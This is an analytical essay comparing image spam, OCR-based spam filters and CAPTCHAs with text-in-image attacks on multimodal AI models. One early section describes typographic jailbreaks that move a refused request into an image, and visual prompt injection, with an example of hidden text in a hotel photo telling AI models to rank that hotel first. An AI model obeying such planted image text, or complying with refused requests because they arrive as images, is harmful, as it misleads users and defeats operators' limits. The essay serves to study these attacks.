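# Image spam and CAPTCHAs as precedents for text hidden in images

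## Background: spam filters, machine reading and multimodal models

Image spam is unsolicited bulk email whose message is a picture of text. Spammers adopted it in the mid-2000s because spam filters could check characters but mostly could not read pictures, while recipients could read the advertisement at once. In the same years, websites used CAPTCHAs to block programs. A CAPTCHA is an automated test, often a line of distorted letters to retype, that is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Text in pictures has since also been used with multimodal models, which are AI models that take both images and text as input. These models sometimes answer a request written inside an image when they would refuse the same request typed as text.

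Each of these cases has a gate (the check a message must pass) and an intended reader (the person or model the sender wants to read the text).

### How a spam filter judged an email

Spam made up over 60% of all email traffic, according to surveys cited in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (Fumera, Pillai and Roli, 2006), and mail providers ran filters on their servers to catch it. Each filter used several tests. The simplest compared the sender's address with a blacklist and a whitelist. Others searched the header for anomalies, searched the subject and body for words typical of spam, or checked whether links led to known spammer sites. Some filters ran all the tests and combined the results, while others started with the tests that needed the least computation and ran the rest only if doubt remained.

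SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, has a set of if-then rules, each with a score that can be positive or negative. It adds up the scores of all the rules an email triggers and labels the email spam if the total exceeds a threshold, 5 by default (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007, *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*).

Two of the usual tests paid little or no attention to what the email meant. A signature is a short code computed from a file, which a filter uses to recognise copies of known spam. An exact signature fails if the spammer alters the file even slightly, so engineers also built "fuzzy" signatures, which are the same for very similar messages and different for others. Wang, Josephson and colleagues, in *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, name two systems that used fuzzy signatures, Vipul's Razor and the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse.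 The Clearinghouse let users at different sites share the signatures of spam they had reported.

The other test was sender reputation. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains how Google applied it to its mail service. Google counted the spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as an internet address or a domain, using both its automatic classifier and users' reports of mistakes. It turned the counts into a score and sent mail from sources with very low scores straight to spam.

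The remaining tests looked at the words, and the obvious method was to search for keywords. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reported that searching for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam Graham had collected, but also 1.2% of his legitimate mail. Blocking a legitimate item is called a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is called a false negative. Graham thought that for most users losing a real email was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. He also noticed that the problem worsens as filters improve, because people stop checking a spam folder that rarely contains real mail. He spent about six months writing rules for individual features of spam and found that the stricter he made them, the more legitimate mail they blocked.

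His alternative was to let the mail itself supply the evidence. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, split them into words and other short strings, and gave each word a probability:

p = B / (G + B)

Here B is the number of times the word occurs in the spam collection divided by the number of spam messages, and G is twice the number of times it occurs in the legitimate collection divided by the number of legitimate messages. He capped both at 1 and kept p between 0.01 and 0.99. The doubling in G is deliberate, a thumb on the scale against false positives. A word that occurred 400 times in the spam and 20 times in the legitimate mail would have B = 0.1 and G = 0.01, and so p of about 0.91. For a new email the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

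P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

Graham's filter treats any message that scores above 0.9 as spam. One message scored 0.9027. The words "madam" and "promotion", each at 0.99, raised its score, while "shortest", at about 0.05, lowered it. Another spam message got through because it happened to contain many programming terms that Graham's friends also used.

Graham reported fewer than 5 missed spams per 1,000 and no false positives. He had trained the filter on his own past mail and used it only on his own mail, which is how he thought everyone should do it. A provider filtering for all its customers has a harder task because, as Fumera and colleagues observe, legitimate email differs a great deal between users, and privacy makes it hard to collect. Still, the statistical approach spread. SpamAssassin included a naive Bayes classifier, which applies Bayes' rule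 and is called naive because it treats each word as independent evidence.

Graham was optimistic because, as he put it, "The Achilles heel of the spammers is their message." They could forge an address or change servers, but they had to deliver the sales pitch, and software that could recognise the pitch would beat them. This assumed that the filter could read the pitch. An email's text arrives as character codes, which both keyword and statistical filters first split into words. A picture of the same text arrives as a grid of coloured dots, so keyword rules find nothing and a statistical classifier has only the text typed around the picture, which was often harmless filler. Signatures and sender checks still worked, though according to Wang and colleagues spammers tried hard to make everything except the image look innocent.

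To apply its text tests to the picture, the filter would first have to convert the picture to characters. Software for that existed, but it was slow for a mail server. Taylor and colleagues give converting images to text as an example of a useful feature that takes a lot of computation when millions of messages arrive each day.

### How classic OCR read a page

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns pictures of text into machine-readable characters. Its designers had office documents in mind. According to *A survey of modern optical character recognition techniques* (Borovikov, 2004), most systems expected black text on a white background, scanned at 200 dots per inch or more. They worked in stages, and a mistake at one stage caused errors in the next.

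The program first cleans the image by reducing it to pure black and white, typically with a brightness threshold, and then applying filters that remove specks, fill holes and mend broken strokes. At low resolution, thresholding tends to break thin lines or fill in small gaps. One system for typewritten pages measured the faults in each image and chose a filter to suit them, which reportedly cut character errors by 38% and word errors by 24%.

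The next stage is segmentation, which separates a line of text into single characters. *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (Smith, 2007) describes how one well-known program does this. Hewlett-Packard developed Tesseract between 1984 and 1994 and released its code in 2005, and it became one of two OCR programs that SpamAssassin could use on attached images. Tesseract traces the outline of every connected patch of ink, gathers the patches into lines, and splits the lines into words at the spaces. Often a patch isn't exactly one letter, because an "r" touches the "m" beside it or a faint "h" has broken into pieces. Tesseract then tries cutting the patch that looks least like a letter at points where its outline bends inward, and keeps the cut only if the result looks more like letters. If cutting doesn't produce a good word, it tries different ways of joining the pieces.

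So segmentation already depends partly on the last stage, recognition, which identifies each separated character. The oldest method lays the unknown shape over a stored template of each letter and counts matching dots. Later methods describe the shape by its features, such as, for a "P", a vertical stroke with a curved stroke at the upper right that encloses a hole. Tesseract breaks the outline into 50 to 100 short pieces and compares them with stored prototypes, which lets it recognise letters with parts missing. It also reads the page twice, using the words it recognised with high confidence the first time to adapt to the page's typeface. A dictionary helps to choose between close matches.

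This worked well on clean print. Smith reports that on four sets of pages scanned at 300 dots per inch, Tesseract got between 1.6% and 2.2% of characters wrong, and between 2.6% and 5.0% of words, leaving out very common ones such as "the". Word errors matter more for spam filtering. The usual measure is the word error rate, the share of words in an image that OCR fails to recognise correctly. Biggio and colleagues count a word as recognised only if every character is right and in the right order. If OCR returns "st0ck" for "stock", the keyword is lost because of one wrong character.

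Borovikov writes that OCR accuracy falls "quite abruptly" even when the image is only slightly degraded. In one comparison he reports, a leading commercial program had a precision (the share of its output that was correct) of 98.5% on journal pages and 77.0% on declassified government papers, but it recovered about 75% of the true text on both. Researchers who catalogued OCR errors concluded that the machines of the time could not read as well as a seven-year-old child, and both spammers and CAPTCHA designers could take advantage of this weakness.

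### How a multimodal model takes in an image

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It turns each short piece of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that encodes something of the piece's meaning and use, and computes its reply from the sequence of embeddings rather than from letters.

For such a model to process pictures, they must be turned into embeddings too. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design of openly available models in three parts. An image encoder, which is also a trained neural network, converts the picture into embeddings. A connector translates these into the numerical space that the language model uses for text. The language model receives the translated picture along with the user's typed words and writes a reply to both. Developers commonly attach the other parts to an existing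 language model. For the MiniGPT-4 models they trained only the connector, while for LLaVA they also trained the language model further.

No separate program in this process cuts a line into letters and passes on a string of characters. The model learns to read from training on tasks such as answering questions about images and recognising the text in them. When it reads a street sign in a photograph, the words on the sign may never exist as characters unless the model writes them in its reply. A check that inspects only the typed part of a request therefore misses the sign, much as a keyword rule misses a picture of a keyword. An operator can also run OCR on the image and check the output, but the model does not need OCR to read the text.

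The gate in this case comes largely from training. Language models learn from text that includes dangerous and offensive material, so a newly trained one can often produce more of the same. Developers filter the training data, then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. This safety training is meant to make the model refuse requests that the developers' policies forbid. It discourages certain answers, but the model may still be able to produce them, which is why an input that gets them out is called a "jailbreak".

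Gong and colleagues put this formally. Take a forbidden request q and a method J that rewrites it as J(q). The method is a jailbreak if

Pr(helpful answer to q, given input J(q)) > Pr(helpful answer to q, given input q)

Because a model's output varies between attempts, the definition compares probabilities. Experimenters estimate these with an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model gives a response it should have refused. These successful attacks correspond to false negatives in spam filtering, and refusals of innocent requests correspond to false positives. The paper's definition of a safe model does not count false positives, so a model that refused everything would qualify. Anyone running a real service has to count both kinds of error, as mail providers did.

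### Attacks by text in an image

A typographic attack places readable text in an image to change a model's conclusions or actions. For example, if someone sticks a paper label reading "lemon" on a lime, a model asked to name the fruit may output "lemon". The text does not have to be an instruction. Whoever controls the object or picture places the text, and the person relying on the model's output is harmed by the error.

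In a typographic jailbreak, the user puts a forbidden request into an image to avoid a refusal. For example, a museum's quiz assistant might have orders not to give away the answers. A child types question four and gets a refusal, then writes the same question in a drawing program, uploads the picture and gets the answer. The child wrote the text and knows what it says, and the museum is the one harmed. If the request is dangerous, the harm can fall on people outside the conversation. It can also fall on the user, and Gong and colleagues mention someone who extracts advice the model is supposed to withhold and then relies on it for an important decision.

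In visual prompt injection, someone other than the user places instructions in an image that a model later processes for the user. For example, a traveller asks an assistant to compare hotels from their web pages, and one hotel has added pale text to its lobby photograph instructing any AI model to rank it first. The traveller may never notice the text and gets bad advice. Gong and colleagues write that in prompt injection the words in the image are in a "power struggle" with the words the user typed, whereas in their own jailbreak the typed words direct the model to carry out what the image contains.

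A defence against one may therefore do nothing about the other. A model that described all text in images but never obeyed it would have ignored the hotel's line. It would also have left the child's question unanswered, but it would do the same to an honest student who photographs a page of homework.

Image spam worked because the filter could not read text that the recipient could. CAPTCHAs also rely on a difference in reading ability, in their case to keep programs out of websites. A multimodal model can read the text in an image, and often the same model is both the filter and the intended reader. However, it can refuse a request in typed text and then follow the same request in an image. The question is how much the history of image spam and CAPTCHAs can teach us about this difference in behavior.

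## How spammers turned their messages into images

A typical image-spam email from 2006 had a picture containing the whole advertisement, some unrelated typed text, and a little HTML (the markup language of web pages) to display the picture.

### Inside one email

The earliest image spam loaded its picture from a website. John Graham-Cumming, a consultant who catalogued spammers' tricks in the Spammers' Compendium, made it his first entry in January 2003. The entry, Virus Bulletin's *The Big Picture* (2003), describes an email made up of one picture inside a link. The mail program fetched the picture when the recipient opened the message. *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) explains that spammers switched to attaching the picture to the email because mail programs such as Thunderbird and Outlook Express began to block remote pictures by default. Most mail programs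 displayed attached pictures automatically, as Fumera and colleagues point out, so the recipient saw the advertisement without clicking on anything.

Spammers added typed text to these emails to mislead statistical filters. By April 2003, some were already putting ordinary, unrelated sentences before and after the picture. In the examples that Fumera and colleagues print, the subject line and body contain only bogus text, sometimes just random words. Graham's formula shows how well this could work. Suppose a filter picks out fifteen words from such an email, and fourteen are harmless ones with a spam probability of 0.2 each. Even if the fifteenth has the maximum probability of 0.99, the formula gives the message a spam probability of less than one in a million. Some spammers chose their text carelessly, though. Fumera and colleagues also show an email whose typed text was easier to identify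 as spam than its pictures were.

Spammers also used filler to keep filters from relying on a signature of the text. Route Fifty's *The new face of spam* (2007) describes "word salad", lines of meaningless word combinations that spammers generated quickly and changed often for this purpose. In *SpamThru Trojan Analysis*, Stewart (2006) analyzed the software behind one spam operation and found that its filler was mostly invisible to someone reading the email in Outlook.

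Spammers also had to get their link past the filter's check for known spammer sites. Some put the address inside the picture and let the reader type it. Graham-Cumming calls this the "tURLing Test", a pun on the Turing test, because typing the address proves that a person is reading the message. His blog post *Yet more spammer image optimization; this time it's pretty* (2006) appears beside an account of "ransom note spam", his name for a variant in which every letter of the address was a separate small picture. Spam that promoted cheap shares needed no address, because the spammer only needed people to read the company's name, buy the shares and push up the price.

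### Templates that OCR misread

Wang and colleagues collected image spam from seven email accounts between December 2006 and February 2007 and concluded that spammers produced it in two steps. First, spammers made a template, a single picture containing the advertisement, and distorted its text so that OCR would misread it (obfuscation). Then a program generated many slightly different copies so that their signatures would not match (randomisation).

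The researchers found four ways of building a template, each of which removed some of the regularity that OCR programs relied on. Spammers made the lines of text wavy, deformed the lettering with irregular handwritten fonts or a mixture of colours, rotated the text, or animated part of the picture, such as the web address.

Biggio and colleagues looked at the obfuscation in their own spam closely enough to write a program that reproduced it. They copied three common techniques:

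- **Random colours.** The program gives every dot of the text its own randomly chosen colour. It builds the background from horizontal streaks, each one dot high and of random length and colour. An OCR program that reduces the picture to black and white with a brightness threshold will then lose parts of letters and keep parts of the background.
- **Crooked letters on a patchwork.** Each letter moves up or down by a random amount, over a background of overlapping coloured shapes. The edges of the shapes get in the way when OCR tries to work out which patches of ink are letters and which line they belong to.
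- **Cuts through the text.** The program draws short horizontal lines over the letters in the same colour as the background. To a person they look like scratches, but they break each letter into fragments that OCR has to put back together.

The first and third techniques, at full strength, kept SpamAssassin's OCR module from flagging a single image, although people could still read them.

In a trick that Graham-Cumming recorded in January 2006 as "Chop GUI", the spammer divided an image into randomly chosen rectangles, and the email's HTML reassembled them on the reader's screen. The cuts could run through a line of text. In another trick from the same month, the spammer typed "Ambien" with a tiny picture in place of the "m", so a filter searching for the drug's name found only the letters on either side.

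Wang and colleagues describe the distortions as CAPTCHA techniques, which spammers had borrowed. eWeek's *The Spammers Strike Back* compares the new spam to the test people had to pass to open a Yahoo Mail account. The kind of distortion that kept spammers' programs from passing Yahoo's test also kept filtering programs from reading spam.

### Making each copy different

Wang and colleagues counted 17 ways of randomising a picture, which fall into six groups according to what they change.

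| What changes | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Placing and size | Moving the picture on its canvas; cropping it; resizing it; rotating the text to a random angle |
| Added marks | Random dots; a bar of similarly coloured dots; a frame of random dots with varying thickness |
| Background | Random lines; lines in random colours; random shapes such as polygons |
| Lettering | A different font; a different size; different colours, even within one letter; fuzzy text and broken lines |
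| Wording | Different phrasing of each line on the same theme; different web addresses for the same products |
| The file | A few altered bits that make no visible difference |

The last of these, altering bits, would have been enough to defeat an exact signature, but only 2 of the 1,071 images that Wang and colleagues sorted into batches relied on it alone. One likely reason is that altered bits alone would not get past a fuzzy signature. In 954 of the images, the spammers had moved the picture on its canvas, often while also using dots or changing the font and colour. Varying the wording could also produce many different messages by itself, since six lines of text with five versions of each give 15,625 combinations before the program changes any colours.

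Spammers could tilt every copy at the same angle as part of the template, or change the angle from copy to copy so that it also served as randomisation. *Image spammers doing the twist* (2007), another post from Graham-Cumming's blog, shows a spammer who chose a new angle for each message and also speckled the whole picture.

Stewart's analysis shows that this work took place on the victims' computers. SpamThru was malware that made infected home computers send spam. Each computer downloaded a package that included the advertisement as a GIF, random phrases for filler, invented sender names and several hundred email addresses. For every message it sent, it changed the width and height of the picture and added a strip of random dots to the bottom. In a second report a month later, Stewart (2006) worked from files on the spammer's control server and put the network at 73,000 computers. At an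 average of five seconds per message, they could in theory have sent over a billion emails a day, each with its own version of the picture.

Spammers designed new advertisements more slowly than they varied old ones. Cosoi (2006), in *The medium or the message*, reported from the security company BitDefender that random noise made almost every image unique, but that new designs appeared at a rate of about one a day. Cosoi also notes that some spammers put the logos of legitimate companies into their pictures, so that a filter that learned such a picture as spam might start to block genuine mail with the same logo.

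### Which came first, obfuscation or OCR?

According to Route Fifty, spammers moved their messages into images once filters became good at checking text, then began slicing up the images once filter developers added OCR. That order is broadly right, but the dates in Graham-Cumming's article don't quite fit it. He places the sliced images in mid-January 2006 and the first random lines and speckles at about the same time. OCR plug-ins for SpamAssassin, the most widely used open-source filter, followed within a couple of months, so some spammers were defending against OCR before that filter had it.

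Spammers could have anticipated OCR, since SpamAssassin's users had discussed it since 2002. Speckles also helped against filters that couldn't read text, because they changed the file's signature. SpamAssassin was free to download, so a spammer could test a message on it and keep adjusting the picture until it passed. In August 2006, Edge (2006) suspected in *Fighting image spam* that spammers were testing messages this way, when messages about shares and medicines were getting past the filter's existing image rules as if written with those rules in mind.

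Fumera and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in 2006 that spammers were not yet obscuring the text in their images. They may have disagreed because much of the mail in their research dated from 2004 and 2005, although they had also counted attachments in mail up to August 2006. They expected that spammers would probably place text on uneven backgrounds or use techniques like those in CAPTCHAs, but thought this was "not of immediate concern". By mid-November, a month before their paper came out, Graham-Cumming had posted samples with crooked letters over randomly coloured polygons, in images whose proportions changed from one message to the next.

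### Hiding the message in an animation

In August 2006 spammers began to use animation. A GIF file can hold several pictures, called frames, and specify how long each should stay on the screen. Mail programs played the animation, but a filter might check only one frame. Virus Bulletin's *Animated Noise* (2006) describes spam that began with frames of random noise, which flashed past almost at once, and put the advertisement in a frame that stayed. Graham-Cumming gives typical timings of a tenth of a second for the noise and ten minutes for the message. In one version the spammer wrote "BUY" in random positions on three of the decoy frames and showed each frame for a hundredth of a second, hoping for a subliminal effect.

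The trick relied on showing the frame with the message for longer than the others, so a filter could check only the frame with the longest display time. Spammers responded by making sure that no single frame contained the message.

Graham-Cumming described the first such method on his blog on 16 October 2006 and catalogued it under the name "strip mining". Virus Bulletin's *Strip Mining* (2006) explains how it worked:

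1. The spammer takes a finished picture, in this case an advertisement for shares, and cuts it into 17 horizontal strips. The cuts run through the lines of text, so few strips contain a complete letter.
2. Each strip becomes a frame of its own, in its correct position, and the rest of the frame is transparent.
3. The mail program plays the frames one after another. Since every frame leaves the earlier ones visible, the picture builds up until the reader sees the whole advertisement.
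4. Two or so further frames follow after a delay of eight minutes. Almost nobody would still have the email open, but a filter that searched the file for the real picture might pick one of these by mistake.

Four days later he posted *Why OCRing spam images is useless* (2006), about a version that split the text dot by dot. To draw a "T" made of 40 black dots, for example, the spammer's program puts about half of them, chosen at random, into the first frame and the rest into the second, so neither a person nor a program can read either frame alone. The second frame is transparent wherever a dot from the first must show through. The first frame appears for a hundredth of a second, then the second covers it, and the completed "T" stays on the screen for 100 seconds until a third frame erases it.

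The title of that post was soon out of date. Graham-Cumming reported in an article on 1 November that the latest version of the OCR plug-in for SpamAssassin merged the frames, as a mail program does, and read the result. The email had to contain everything the recipient's mail program needed to rebuild the message, so the filter could rebuild it too. By then other spammers were trying simpler methods, such as switching from GIF to PNG files, damaging their files on purpose to make them hard to decompress, or labelling a GIF as a JPEG.

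### What the reader would put up with

Animation appealed to spammers partly because the finished picture could be perfectly clear. Distorting the text to confuse OCR could also confuse the recipients, who had no reason to make an effort to read an email they hadn't asked for.

There are signs that the need to stay readable held spammers back. In 2006 some of them tried strange, badly drawn fonts that were almost impossible to read. Graham-Cumming saw the tactic fade away and assumed that the advertisements hadn't brought in any business, though he had no sales figures. Wang and colleagues found some kinds of randomisation easier to detect than they had expected, and thought that spammers made only modest changes to keep the message readable. Some spammers were less careful. Symantec's *Spam Beat* (2010) mocks a picture that may well have got past a filter but was so mangled that the writer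 could not make out the product or the web address.

Phishers, who pose as a bank or another trusted business to get passwords and account numbers, often put their text in an image too, but they could distort it even less. People used to clean, well-designed messages from their bank would be suspicious of crooked letters on a speckled background. Fumera and colleagues therefore argued that the most harmful kind of spam would have to stay as "clean" as possible, and clean text was the kind that OCR could read.

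## Spam filters that read the text in the image

Fumera and colleagues treated the text in an image and the text in the body of an email as two ways of encoding the same message, so a filter could run OCR on the image and pass the result to its existing text classifier. In a 2006 experiment, they measured how much this helped a filter on spam from 2004 and 2005, when, by their account, spammers had not yet begun to distort the text in their images.

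### Adding the picture's words

For the OCR, they used the commercial program ABBYY FineReader 7.0 with its default settings, except that they fixed the resolution at 75 dots per inch because the value recorded in several image files was wrong.

Their classifier was a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples how to separate two groups. The researchers turned each email into a list of numbers, one for each word in a vocabulary of up to 20,000 words. In the version they report in detail, each number is the word's share of the email, so "stock" occurring 4 times in an email of 200 words gives 0.02. During training the machine gives every word a weight. It then scores a new email by adding up

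f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the x's are the email's numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The filter treats the email as spam if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on a separate batch of emails, choosing the value that let through the least spam while blocking no more than a fixed share of the legitimate mail.

The classifier learned only from typed text in the subject lines and bodies of emails. It used OCR text from images only when classifying new emails. This kept OCR errors out of its vocabulary, so a misreading such as "st0ck" added nothing to the score.

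The spam came from the researchers' own mailboxes, about 21,000 messages, of which roughly 4% had pictures containing text. The legitimate mail came from Enron, the energy company whose employees' emails became public. The researchers sorted all the mail by date so that the classifier was always trained on older mail and tested on newer mail, as it would be in use. The table shows the share of spam with pictures that the classifier missed, using a 20,000-word vocabulary, at three limits on how much legitimate mail it could block.

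| Text used to judge emails with pictures | Limit 5% | Limit 3% | Limit 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and body only | 7.7% | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Subject, body and image text (OCR) | 3.8% | 8.4% | 25.3% |
| Subject, body and image text (typed in by hand) | 4.0% | 7.1% | 24.6% |
| Image text only (OCR) | 4.8% | 8.0% | 19.0% |
| Image text only (typed in by hand) | 5.5% | 8.0% | 19.2% |

At the 1% limit, ignoring the body worked better than combining it with the picture, probably because harmless filler in the body lowered the score. At the 5% limit the combination did slightly better. Filtering on the body alone caught most of these emails because many of them also had typed text that was easy to recognise as spam.

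These percentages rest on few emails, as the three test batches contained 85, 63 and 297 with pictures. In a larger test on SpamArchive, a public collection of spam donated by users, the gain at the 1% limit was smaller. The share missed fell from 30.0% with the body alone to 25.0% with both texts and 22.9% with the image text alone. Among the emails with pictures in the first collection, adding the image text let the classifier catch another 19.5% at the 1% limit, averaged over all vocabulary sizes, but made it miss 3.9% that it had caught from the body alone.

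The researchers also typed out the text in the images by hand to see how much perfect transcription would help. The results were no better than with OCR, and in some cases slightly worse. Some of the words that OCR misread were ordinary business terms that also appeared in Enron's legitimate mail, so reading them correctly made the images look less like spam.

OCR recovered enough words from these pictures for the classifier to work with, but the classifier still missed some spam because the words didn't look enough like spam. That result depends on the pictures being clean. Fumera and colleagues didn't test how increasing OCR error would affect the classifier, though they thought this would matter once spammers began to obscure their text.

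None of the legitimate emails in the experiment contained images, so reading the text in images could reduce missed spam but could not make the filter block a legitimate email. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They expected legitimate emails with the whole message in an image to be rare.

### SpamAssassin's OCR rules

The plug-ins for SpamAssassin were simpler. Maarten de Boer wrote the first, the OCR plug-in, to stop particular spam he was receiving. It runs a free OCR program, gocr, on attached GIF pictures and searches the output for eight words or parts of words: "company", "money", "stock", "million", "thousand", "buy", "price" and "don't". If it finds enough of them, it adds 3 points to the email's spam score. De Boer's published code requires more than one hit, but Biggio and colleagues, who tested the plug-in, say one keyword is enough.

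Since the default threshold is 5, this rule can't block an email by itself. For example, an advertisement for shares might get 2 points because the sending computer is on a blacklist and 1.2 because the email is a picture with hardly any text. The total is 3.2, so the filter delivers it. If the OCR rule recognises its keywords, the total rises to 6.2 and the email goes to the spam folder. But if the spammer also adds some friendly filler and the naive Bayes classifier subtracts 1.5 points, the total falls to 4.7 and the filter delivers the email despite the recognised keywords.

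The OCR plug-in looks only for exact keywords. Christian Holler's FuzzyOcr, which he developed from de Boer's code, accepts approximate matches. It ignores case, strips out numbers and special characters, and then counts how many letters it would have to add, delete or replace to turn the text into the keyword. It divides that count by the length of the keyword:

distance = (additions + deletions + replacements) / letters in the keyword

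The plug-in's Apache page gives the example of the word "investor", which OCR has returned as "IN\lESTORS" by misreading the V as a backslash and a small L. The plug-in strips the backslash and finds "inlestor", which differs from the keyword in one letter out of eight, a distance of 0.125. This counts as a match because the default limit is 0.25 in the configuration file that Debian, a free operating system, ships with the plug-in. The string "st0ck" also matches, since it becomes "stck" and lacks one letter out of five. But one wrong letter in "buy" gives a distance of 0.33, so OCR still has to read the shortest keywords perfectly.

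FuzzyOcr also gives more points. By default, two matches add 5 points and each further match adds 1, so the image alone can bring an email to the spam threshold. The plug-in also adds points for some damaged and mislabelled files: 1.5 for a GIF labelled as a JPEG, 2.5 for a corrupted GIF, and 5 for a GIF too damaged to repair.

A looser matching rule can block more real mail. In a comment below Edge's article of August 2006, FuzzyOcr's developer wrote that the only legitimate pictures likely to trigger it were screenshots, and that a screenshot containing actual spam words would probably be blocked. Another commenter thought fuzzy matching was the wrong approach and suggested passing the raw OCR output to the statistical classifier, which he said would soon learn that odd spellings such as "INVESToR" came from pictures and meant spam. The developer replied that gocr's mistakes varied with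 the colours, fonts and sizes in the picture, and that its output contained more junk than useful words.

A third plug-in, BayesOCR, did pass the text to SpamAssassin's classifier, following the method of Fumera and colleagues. Gargiulo and Sansone later tested BayesOCR and FuzzyOcr on 3,395 emails with pictures from a student mail server in Naples (*Visual and OCR-Based Features for Detecting Image Spam*, 2008). They found that both did clearly worse than their own classifier, which looked for signs of distortion.

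### Ten degrees of distortion

Biggio and colleagues wanted to measure how much distortion it took to defeat the OCR plug-in, and how much defeating it affected the whole filter. They chose de Boer's plug-in because it did not clean up the image first and only looked for keywords, so any change in its results would come from the distortion.

They needed the same advertisement at many levels of distortion, which no collection of real spam could supply. They therefore took 1,779 spam emails with pictures that they had received between July 2006 and February 2007, and replaced the pictures with their own, leaving the rest of each email unchanged. The starting picture was clean, used a font that gocr read easily, and contained several of the plug-in's keywords. They then distorted it with three techniques copied from spammers: random colours, crooked letters over a patchwork, and thin cuts through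 the text.

To put the distortion on a scale, they used the word error rate. They ran gocr and Tesseract on a text of 80 different words, so a program that misread 60 of them had a word error rate of 75%. They changed one setting of the distortion program at a time and kept the settings that clearly affected the error rate. For each of these they chose a lowest value l and a highest value u, with u set so that a person could still read the text. The degree of obfuscation d is how far a setting has moved from l to u:

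setting = l + d × (u − l)

For a setting that runs from 10 to 50, a degree of 60% gives 34. The researchers used a logarithmic scale for the cuts, where the error rate did not rise evenly with the settings. A degree of 100% means the heaviest distortion that they still considered readable, so a degree of 60% doesn't mean that OCR misread 60% of the words.

For each technique, every one of the 1,779 emails got its own randomly generated picture at each of ten degrees, from 10% to 100%. That comes to over 53,000 pictures.

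The OCR rule caught every email when the picture was clean. With random colours, its detection rate fell very quickly, even at low strength. With crooked letters it fell slowly, and the rule still caught about 66% of emails at full strength. Cuts made much less difference until their strength passed 80%, when detection collapsed. At full strength, the rule caught no emails with either random colours or cuts.

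A keyword rule can work despite a high word error rate because it needs only one or two words. Suppose a picture contains eight keywords, one match is enough to flag it, and OCR misreads each word independently. At a word error rate of 50%, the chance of finding at least one keyword is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. At 80% it is still 83%, but at 95% it drops to 34%. In real pictures, errors tend to occur together because the same distortion covers every word, so the true figures would differ. But the example shows how detection can keep working when most of the text is unreadable, then fail after a small further increase in errors.

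### What the other rules caught

The researchers then ran all of SpamAssassin on the same emails, with and without its naive Bayes classifier and with and without its network rules. They had trained the classifier on 5,273 spam and 3,515 legitimate emails, and the network rules include checks of the sender against blacklists. The researchers also installed the clients for three services that share signatures of known spam.

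With both the classifier and the network rules on, the filter caught between 75% and 90% of the emails even when distortion had defeated the OCR rule. It could catch the remaining 10% to 25%, depending on the technique, only by reading the picture. It did worst with both off. The network rules alone did much better than the classifier alone. This makes sense because spammers wrote their filler to mislead classifiers, and distorting a picture doesn't hide the computer that sent it.

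These rates may somewhat overstate the filter's performance. Blacklists and shared signatures improve as people report spam. The emails had arrived by February 2007 and the article came out in November, so the lists may have had months to add senders that were new when the spam first went out. The researchers also reported only how much spam the filter caught, not how much legitimate mail it blocked.

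The second experiment restored the original pictures and added 253 emails that had more than one picture. With the classifier and network rules on, SpamAssassin caught over 80% of this real spam without OCR, and the OCR plug-in added 6 percentage points. The plug-in's rule fired on about 25% of the emails, so about three-quarters of its hits were on emails the filter would have caught anyway. Whenever the rule fired, its 3 points and those from the other rules were together enough to mark the email as spam.

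About 15% of the spam still got through with OCR, so it caught somewhat under a third of the spam that the filter had missed without it.

In the earlier experiment on clean pictures, reading the image text alone had roughly halved the misses at the 1% limit. The two results are compatible because the test conditions were so different. Fumera and colleagues had tested a text classifier by itself, using commercial OCR on undistorted pictures. Biggio and colleagues tested a complete filter, using free OCR and a short list of keywords, on pictures from the months when spammers were working hardest to defeat OCR. Reading the image text helped most when the text was clean and the filter had little other information.

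Biggio and colleagues concluded that OCR was useful mainly against phishing and other spam whose senders needed clean images. They thought better OCR, adapted to the low resolution of spam images, could catch more spam but would take more computing. In a short article from early 2007, *The emerging role of visual pattern recognition in spam filtering*, Roli, Fumera and Pillai had warned that if researchers developed software that could read deliberately obscured text, spammers could use similar software to solve CAPTCHAs.

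### The cost of reading every picture

In *Image validator/OCR SA plugin*, Blapp (2006) reports that his plug-in took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to process an average picture on a mail server with a 3 GHz Pentium 4 in April 2006. He limited it to 5 seconds per picture and three pictures per email.

One such processor could read about 345,000 pictures a day at a quarter of a second each. A provider that received ten million emails a day with one picture each would need about 29 processors running constantly. But an email with three pictures that each reached the five-second limit would take 15 seconds, and ten million of those a day would need over 1,700 processors. Spammers designed the pictures, so they had some control over how long the filter took to read them.

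Blapp also had reason to accept the extra computation for OCR, because SpamAssassin's simpler rules, which only checked whether an email was mostly a picture, matched almost 45% of all the mail on his server. He reduced their scores to cut down on false positives. His OCR plug-in flagged 9,572 of 78,050 messages in the part of a day he reported, and the filter classified all but 14 of those as spam.

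The computing load of OCR was harder for larger organisations to accept. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Dealing with images in your spam*, by a volunteer who ran FuzzyOcr on his family's mail server, judged that running OCR on all incoming mail would be too heavy a load for most large organisations. ServerWatch's *Image-Based Spam Hits Servers* warned that examining pictures could hold up the mail queue until email bounced or got lost. Rajabiun, in *High-speed image part recognition*, called computing power the most pressing problem that image spam raised, and reported that many administrators had restricted their users' ability to receive images. He worked for a company offering a faster alternative, so he had a reason to emphasise this problem.

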